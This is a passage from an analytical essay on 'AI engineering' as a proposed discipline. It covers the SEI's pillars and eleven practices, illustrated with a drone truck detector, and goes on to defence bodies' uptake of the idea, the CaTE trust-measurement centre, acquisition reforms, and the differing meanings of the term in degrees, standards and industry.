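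The pillars can conflict here. Heim and Frank note that methods such as using several models together often need more computing power, which is a problem for small devices at the front line. Say the truck detector takes up 1 gigabyte of memory and the drone has 4. Five detectors that check one another would be more robust, but they would not fit.

The team could shrink all five detectors and lose some accuracy. It could keep one detector with a simple confidence check, which will miss mistakes the detector makes with high confidence. Or it could send the images to a larger computer on the ground, over a radio link that an enemy might jam. The pillars don't determine which option is best, but the mission often does. If the air force wants monthly traffic counts, the images can be analyzed after the drone lands, but if it wants to warn a convoy, the drone has to analyze them during the flight.

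### The eleven practices

The eleven practices in the SEI's 2019 report fall into five groups.

The first group covers choosing the problem and the team. Horneman and colleagues advise checking that AI both can and should solve the problem, that the data exist and that nothing simpler would do. The air force should buy a traffic counter if it only wants to count trucks at its own gate, but a detector makes more sense for watching 400 kilometres of remote road. They also recommend a mixed software team, which on this project would include an imagery analyst who can tell a fuel tanker from a milk lorry.

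The next two practices deal with data and models. Teams should take data seriously and plan for changes in the environment, bias and deliberate tampering throughout the system's life. For the detector, that means checking whether all the training images come from summer and noticing when a new camera saves its files in a different format. Teams should then choose an algorithm based on what it has to do, not on its popularity. A popular model that describes a whole scene in words is a poor choice if the analyst needs positions on a map and the drone has little memory.

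The next recommended practices cover security and tracing. Because attackers can get at an AI system through its data and model as well as its code, the recommendations include continuous monitoring, repeated evaluation and ways to limit the damage. They also include checkpoints that let a team recover from a fault, trace a result and justify a decision. Six months after a mission, for example, an inquiry may ask why the system labelled a farmer's lorry as military. A team that replaces its model once a month may be able to identify the version responsible from a record of the dates, but if the model changes after every flight, the team has to link each image to the exact version that examined it.

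Four practices deal with uncertain output and constant change. One is to keep checking and improving the system using people's experience of it, collecting their feedback automatically where possible. The report also warns about automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine suggests. With the detector, this bias makes the feedback unreliable, because an analyst who has stopped checking will confirm wrong detections, and the system will collect them as correct examples for the next round of training.

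Another practice is to design for ambiguity in the output. The map could show a truck detected at 60 per cent confidence differently from one at 95 per cent, though even 95 per cent may be too uncertain for some missions. The authors also recommend loosely coupled parts, which a team can replace separately. That is harder than it sounds, because a new detector may work with the old map without any error message, but its confidence scores may mean something different. If 90 per cent confidence used to mean 90 correct detections in 100 and now means 70, the map has become less reliable even though nobody has changed it.

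The last practice in this group is to commit enough time and expertise to keep changing the system throughout its life. For the air force, this means paying people to label new images long after the detector first works.

Finally, Horneman and colleagues recommend treating ethics as a matter of both software design and policy. The drone's pictures of roads will also show homes and the people who visit them. The air force needs a policy on whether it may keep those pictures, and engineers would have to design the system to delete them automatically after 30 days. Horneman and colleagues also treat how a system is used as an ethical issue, so a team that built the detector to count traffic should reconsider the ethics if someone wants to use it to choose targets.

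### The evidence for the practices

Horneman and colleagues say that the practices draw on their own work in software engineering, cybersecurity and applied AI. Advice from experienced people is often good, but the report offers no data to check it against. It says that teams significantly underestimate the resources they need "nine out of ten times", but gives no source. The phrase may be a figure of speech. If it comes from a count of projects, readers would want to know how many were counted and how large a shortfall had to be to count as significant.

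Research by others supports part of the diagnosis. The practices address requirements and data, the problems that stood out in *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering*. This suggests that the practices target real problems, but it doesn't show that teams who follow them do better. Showing that would take a comparison of similar teams with and without the practices, or at least a record of costs and savings like Raytheon's.

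The practices are also too general to test. Two teams could do quite different things and both sincerely claim to have chosen the right algorithm for their needs. A testable version of the advice on tracing might require the team to produce, within an hour, the image, model version and confidence behind any mark on the map.

Perhaps half of the eleven practices would suit any large software project. In an October 2021 talk, Dzombak presented three of them alongside the pillars: choosing the right problem, including specialists on the team, and attending to ethics. These are sensible but don't require a new discipline. The advice on tracing models as they change and interpreting uncertain output is more specific to AI, so it is a better argument for a new discipline.

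The SEI has since added to the list. The 2019 report left the buying of AI systems for military missions to future reports, and *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Machine Learning (ML) Acquisition and Policy Implications* (Novak, 2021) covers that subject. In September 2022, the SEI held a webcast on how to mature AI practices using the existing body of knowledge (Software Engineering Institute, 2022).

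The Software Engineering Institute's later tools are more promising as engineering because they turn general advice into procedures other teams can repeat. *Artificial Intelligence Engineering*, a list of the institute's blog posts, describes two. Machine Learning Test and Evaluation (MLTE) is a process and a tool for testing machine learning systems, and one of the four people who introduced it works at the US Army's AI Integration Center. Portend is open-source software that simulates drift, a change in the data a model receives, and identifies measurements that would detect it once the model is in use. The air force could use the same approach to add artificial snow to its desert images and find out before winter whether its monitoring would raise an alarm.

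## How defence bodies and universities took up the idea

By 2026 defence bodies and universities were often using the term "AI engineering" and had funded some centres or degree courses. But a department can fund a centre for years without running any project differently. Changes in how engineers work are harder to find, and harder still to trace to Gaston or the SEI.

### The advisory bodies

The Defense Innovation Board, an independent committee that advises the Defense Department, spent 15 months on ethics principles for military AI. In October 2019 it proposed five principles and twelve recommendations. The third recommendation in its *AI Principles* was to "cultivate and grow the field of AI engineering". The board wanted the department's research office and laboratories to build on their existing engineering practices, work more closely with AI researchers and create openings for people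 early in their careers. Under the board's principle that AI should be traceable, the department's AI engineering also had to be advanced enough for technical experts to understand how a system was made and to audit its data and methods.

The board pointed out that people put up bridges and buildings before civil engineering became a formal discipline, and that many unforeseen accidents followed. It cited the computer scientist Michael Jordan for the view that AI might become a new engineering discipline in the same way. Shaw's history of bridges supports the board's argument, because the science existed long before engineers applied it routinely to whole bridges.

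The board pointed to the Navy's nuclear-powered ships as a model of what the department could achieve. The ships had run for more than 6,900 reactor-years without an accident that harmed people or marine life. This impressive record came from applying established engineering very carefully, so it supports more rigour in AI work but doesn't show that AI engineering has to be a new discipline.

The board mentioned neither Gaston nor the SEI, but one of its members, Michael McQuade, was vice president for research at their university, Carnegie Mellon. GovCIO Media's *Defense Innovation Board Proposes Key AI Ethics Principles* reports that McQuade presented the proposals and put AI engineering among the four most important recommendations. The endorsement therefore did not come entirely from outside Carnegie Mellon, but this is no evidence that Gaston was involved.

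Gaston's link to the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress set up to advise it, is better documented. In September 2021 he discussed how to scale up AI with Steve Chien, one of the commissioners, and Jane Pinelis, who ran testing at the department's Joint AI Center. The Software Engineering Institute advertised the session as a partnership between the university and the commission, and said viewers would learn how AI engineering could help with scaling.

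MeriTalk's *Feds Offer Recommendations on Scaling AI* reports what the other two speakers said. Chien called justified confidence in AI systems the critical issue for getting them into wide use. Pinelis wanted people to know where testers had tried a system, what it did badly and where nobody had tried it, rather than trust it blindly.

According to MeriTalk, the commission recommended more research on robustness and on how people and AI work together, which the SEI's pillars also cover. But it wanted existing bodies to do the work, with the National Institute of Standards and Technology supplying standards and measures and the Defense Department adapting its testing policies. Agreeing with these recommendations doesn't require a view on whether AI engineering is a discipline.

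### A centre for measuring trust

The Defense Department went further than a recommendation in 2023, when it funded work that the SEI described as AI engineering. Its research and engineering office and the SEI opened the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) that year. In Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems*, SEI director Paul Nielsen said the institute was "uniquely positioned" for the job because of its work to define AI engineering. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to launch pilot focused on ‘calibrated trust’ in AI* put the funding at about $20 million.

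Trust is calibrated when people rely on a system as much as it deserves. A tester can't measure this only by recording how often people agree with the system. Suppose the truck detector marks 100 vehicles and 80 of the marks are right. Two analysts each accept 80 marks, so both agree with the detector as often as it is right. But the first accepts 76 right marks and 4 wrong ones, while the second accepts 64 right and 16 wrong. The second analyst accepts right and wrong marks at the same rate, 80 per cent, which is no better than picking them at random.

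When the university announced CaTE, it said there were no established standards for testing and measuring calibrated trust. CaTE shared out some of the work of writing them. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, by Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, describes how an Army laboratory at the Armaments Center took on standards for AI-enabled weapons. In April 2025 CaTE published a guidebook on developing and testing lethal autonomous weapons that use machine learning. The research notes *CaTE guidebook publication details and scope* (2026) list the guidebook's four authors, including Andrew Mellinger, who had also helped write the SEI's eleven practices.

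The guidebook is more specific than the 2019 advice, but it still consists of recommendations, and its effect depends on whether weapons programmes follow them. Testing in the department seems to have been changing slowly. In September 2025, Pomales and Charnetzki (2025) argued in *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* that the department would benefit from treating test and evaluation as a process that starts at the beginning of a system's life, rather than as a single event. Gaston had asked in 2021 where testing belongs in the development of a model, and their advice suggests that testing throughout development had still not become routine four years later.

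### The push for speed

On 29 September 2025 the SEI released a half-hour podcast in which Gaston talked to Matt Butkovic, who works on cyber risk at the institute. According to the description of the Software Engineering Institute's *Delivering Next-Generation AI Capabilities* (2025), they discussed test and evaluation, the importance of hands-on experience with AI systems, and why government needs to keep working with industry on defence technology. The importance of hands-on experience follows from Gaston's contrast between written and learned behaviour, because if nobody can predict a model's behaviour by reading the model, people have to use it to find out how it behaves.

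By then the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, was trying to speed up acquisition. O'Hearn and Smith (2026) recount these changes in *Transforming Acquisition for Speed, Agility, and Effectiveness*, written with their SEI colleague Rita Creel. In March 2025 Secretary Pete Hegseth made the Software Acquisition Pathway, a faster route for buying software, the preferred route for all software development in the department's programmes. The pathway's rules, which date from 2020, require a programme to show that its software is usable in operations within a year of first committing development money. An executive order on faster procurement followed in April, and a strategy to transform the whole acquisition system followed in November. In January 2026 Hegseth announced a new AI strategy and what *Techquisition*, from the investors' podcast Mission Matters, describes as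 a series of reforms to the department's innovation organisations.

The Software Engineering Institute has responded by presenting AI engineering as a way to go fast. It advertised *AI for the Warfighter*, a January 2026 podcast with Carol Smith and Brigid O'Hearn, by saying that getting AI to warfighters "requires disciplined AI Engineering".

In 2019 the SEI wrote mostly for teams that build AI systems, but a workshop it ran in 2025 produced ten practices for people who buy them. Several are familiar from the earlier advice, such as starting from the mission need, preparing the data and choosing replaceable parts. The new ones include running a small pilot with real users before issuing a contract, and making the vendor explain how the model was trained, how it reaches decisions and when it will change.

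O'Hearn and Smith also tell buyers to disregard any system that its vendor describes as opaque or a black box. Taken literally, this advice is hard to follow, since Gaston's own slides list opacity as a typical feature of machine learning. A vendor can say what data a large model learned from, but often can't say why it gave a particular answer. The rule is more useful for screening out vendors who won't discuss what they do know than for judging models. The SEI team calls its practices a "starter set" and says a comprehensive set needs more work.

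DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* quotes the AI safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf, who noted that the Department of Defense had cut its Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in half. She took this as a sign of much faster adoption without the rigorous processes in place since the 1980s.

The department's head of responsible AI, Matthew Kuan Johnson, gave a more hopeful account at a workshop in September 2025. The Systems Engineering Research Center, a university centre working for the department, summarised his talk in its report (SERC, 2025). Johnson said his office was helping to create a faster route for buying AI that would not sacrifice assurance. It was also building testbeds where the armed services could run their own benchmarks, and a protected environment where developers could gather evidence of a system's safety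 as they worked on it. This is the best sign of changing practice in the department, but the summary does not link it to the SEI.

Automation may let testers do more in less time, but some evidence depends on how much a system is used. A short trial of the truck detector can easily miss a rare fault, just as ten runs could have missed the problem at UK AISI. Simulated flights help only if they can reproduce the fault. This will matter more if trials get shorter while use expands. In February 2026, Susan Davenport, the chief data and AI officer of the Department of the Air Force, said in AFA's *Accelerating AI* that her department was already "moving beyond pilots and proofs of concept".

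### One field or two?

Researchers also adopted the name. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence held a symposium on AI engineering in 2022, and the SEI issued a call for papers on safety-critical AI in 2025. A young field needs such opportunities to meet and publish, but they don't establish whether it is separate from neighbouring fields, which had strong claims to the subject at two larger meetings.

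The September 2025 workshop where Johnson spoke was the sixth in a series, and more than 250 people from universities, industry and government registered. Its organisers divide the subject into AI for systems engineering, where engineers use AI as a tool, and systems engineering for AI, where they apply established methods to systems that contain AI. Systems engineering for AI covers much the same topics as AI engineering, but under the name of an older discipline.

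Gaston was one of four panellists in a session on humans and AI systems. SERC reports the panel's views jointly. The panellists agreed that systems with AI are harder to engineer than systems without it. They thought engineers would have to move from deterministic thinking to working with probabilities, and that organisations might need specialist teams to maintain AI systems through updates and retraining. They also said that people use a lot of unspoken judgement when they follow instructions, so instructions for AI have to be more specific.

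These views fit Gaston's argument that AI systems are different, but the panel also wanted engineers to borrow from other fields, for instance by using cognitive science to measure how well people and AI perform together. An industry panel at the same event said AI should be treated as an engineering discipline, by which it meant making safety and certification work similarly rigorous to that for traditional systems.

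The other meeting, in June 2023, is more awkward for the case for separation, because the SEI co-hosted it and the organisers' report calls software engineering and AI engineering "closely related disciplines". About 70 people from federal agencies, laboratories and companies met at the National Science Foundation. The report, *U.S. Leadership in Software Engineering & AI Engineering* (2023), published through NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, says that AI has demanding requirements of its own but that people still implement it in software.

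One of the meeting's five main conclusions was that it was imperative to redefine software engineering to include generative AI and other new technologies, and to rethink how universities teach it. Participants also started from an SEI research agenda that treats the engineering of AI-enabled systems as one area of software engineering. The guest list may explain some of this, since people invited to discuss the future of software engineering were unlikely to assign a large part of it to another discipline. Still, the organisers came from the SEI's software side, so even within the institute people drew the boundary between software engineering and AI engineering in different places.

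### Other uses of the name

William Sanders, then dean of engineering at Carnegie Mellon, gave a keynote at the 2023 meeting that used the name AI engineering in yet another way. Sanders's slides set out four pillars:

- engineering the mechanisms of AI, such as its hardware, networks and security
- putting AI into engineered products
- redefining engineering itself with AI
- teaching AI engineering

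The organisers recorded the fourth as working within ethical constraints, which appears on the slides as a principle rather than a pillar.

Sanders illustrated the second pillar with research on people who have lost movement in an arm after a stroke. Wearable sensors detect what the person is trying to do, and a controller chooses a pattern of electrical stimulation for the spinal cord. Researchers use data on muscle activity, joint force and movement to learn which patterns work, and they narrow the search by building in what they know about how nerves and muscles behave. Sanders's main point was that an engineer who knows the domain can make the algorithm work much better, so AI has to be part of the design from the start.

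His example for the third pillar was an AI program that managed people. Teams designed drones and delivery routes while the program tracked how often they talked, what they said and what they changed. When a team got off track, the program sent a suggestion, such as to share goals more. Sanders reported that the program did as well as a human manager. Managing teams has little to do with making an AI system dependable, and it would not fit easily under any of the SEI's pillars.

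The Engineering Research Visioning Alliance, which identifies research priorities for engineers, gives an account closer to Sanders's, in which engineering knowledge improves AI and AI improves engineering. In industry, an "AI engineer" is often someone who builds applications on models that another company trained.

| Use of the name | Main content | What it leaves out or treats lightly |
|---|---|---|
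| The SEI's pillars | Building, testing and securing AI systems for a mission and its users | How AI changes engineers' own work |
| Sanders's pillars | AI hardware, AI in physical products, AI as a design tool, teaching | Human oversight of systems in use |
| June 2023 workshop | AI systems and AI coding tools, as part of a wider software engineering | A separate profession |
| Engineering Research Visioning Alliance | Research in which engineering and AI improve each other | Procedures for a project team |
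| Common industry use | Applications built around ready-made models | Training the model, and often strong evidence of safety |

These uses overlap, and one person could do several of these jobs. But a hospital that advertised for an AI engineer might get applications from people who test diagnostic systems, people who design stimulators and people who connect chatbots to databases, with little training in common. People who count job titles or courses as evidence that AI engineering has become established may be adding up different fields.

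### Degrees, standards and results

By June 2023 Carnegie Mellon had introduced seven master's degrees in AI engineering in Pittsburgh, which Sanders described as the first coordinated set in the country. The university's only degree in engineering AI without a branch attached was then at its campus in Kigali, Rwanda, which launched it in 2021. Each Pittsburgh degree belongs to an established branch of engineering, such as mechanical, chemical or biomedical, so together they look more like seven specialisms than a single new discipline. This arrangement suits Sanders's view that AI will transform every kind of engineering.

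Sanders's slides don't credit Gaston or the SEI with these degrees. Gaston's 2021 slides for a national security workshop at MIT Lincoln Laboratory list him as an adjunct associate professor in Carnegie Mellon's Institute for Software Research, but these degrees are in the university's engineering college.

Standards have begun to appear. In 2025 IEEE published IEEE 3119, for organisations that buy AI products and services. It covers commercial products bought under contract and excludes systems that a buyer develops itself or jointly with a supplier, so it would not apply to a team building its own truck detector. O'Hearn and Smith say that several of the new standards and guides adapt conventional steps for developing and buying technology. This work is useful, and it suggests that the people writing standards mostly see AI as something to fit into existing practice.

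Professional certification is less advanced. Shortly before CaTE opened, Kim Sablon, the Defense Department official responsible for it, told DefenseScoop that using AI responsibly would require degree programmes or professional certification in AI testing. Carnegie Mellon offers online certificate courses in AI engineering, but these certificates show only that someone has taken a course. Professional certification requires practitioners to agree on what a competent AI engineer must be able to do, which is difficult while the term covers so many jobs.

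The important question for a buyer is whether AI engineering produces better systems. The reports of the 2023 and 2025 workshops and the SEI's 2026 paper on acquisition do not compare projects that used AI engineering with projects that did not. The measured gains in the 2025 report come from using AI to speed up engineering. Edward Bauer of the Army's Armaments Center described how machine learning had cut an analysis of defences against drones from months to days. Such gains are little evidence of whether engineering methods made the AI more dependable.

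Crichton, Reddy and Ji (2026) write in *Operationalizing AI Guidance* that many organisations still struggle to integrate AI, and that in some cases it fails to support an organisation's mission or even undermines it. Researchers have developed many useful techniques, they say, but practitioners can easily lose sight of them among everything else being published. If they are right, showing a project team which practices to use first will help more than giving it another list of recommendations.
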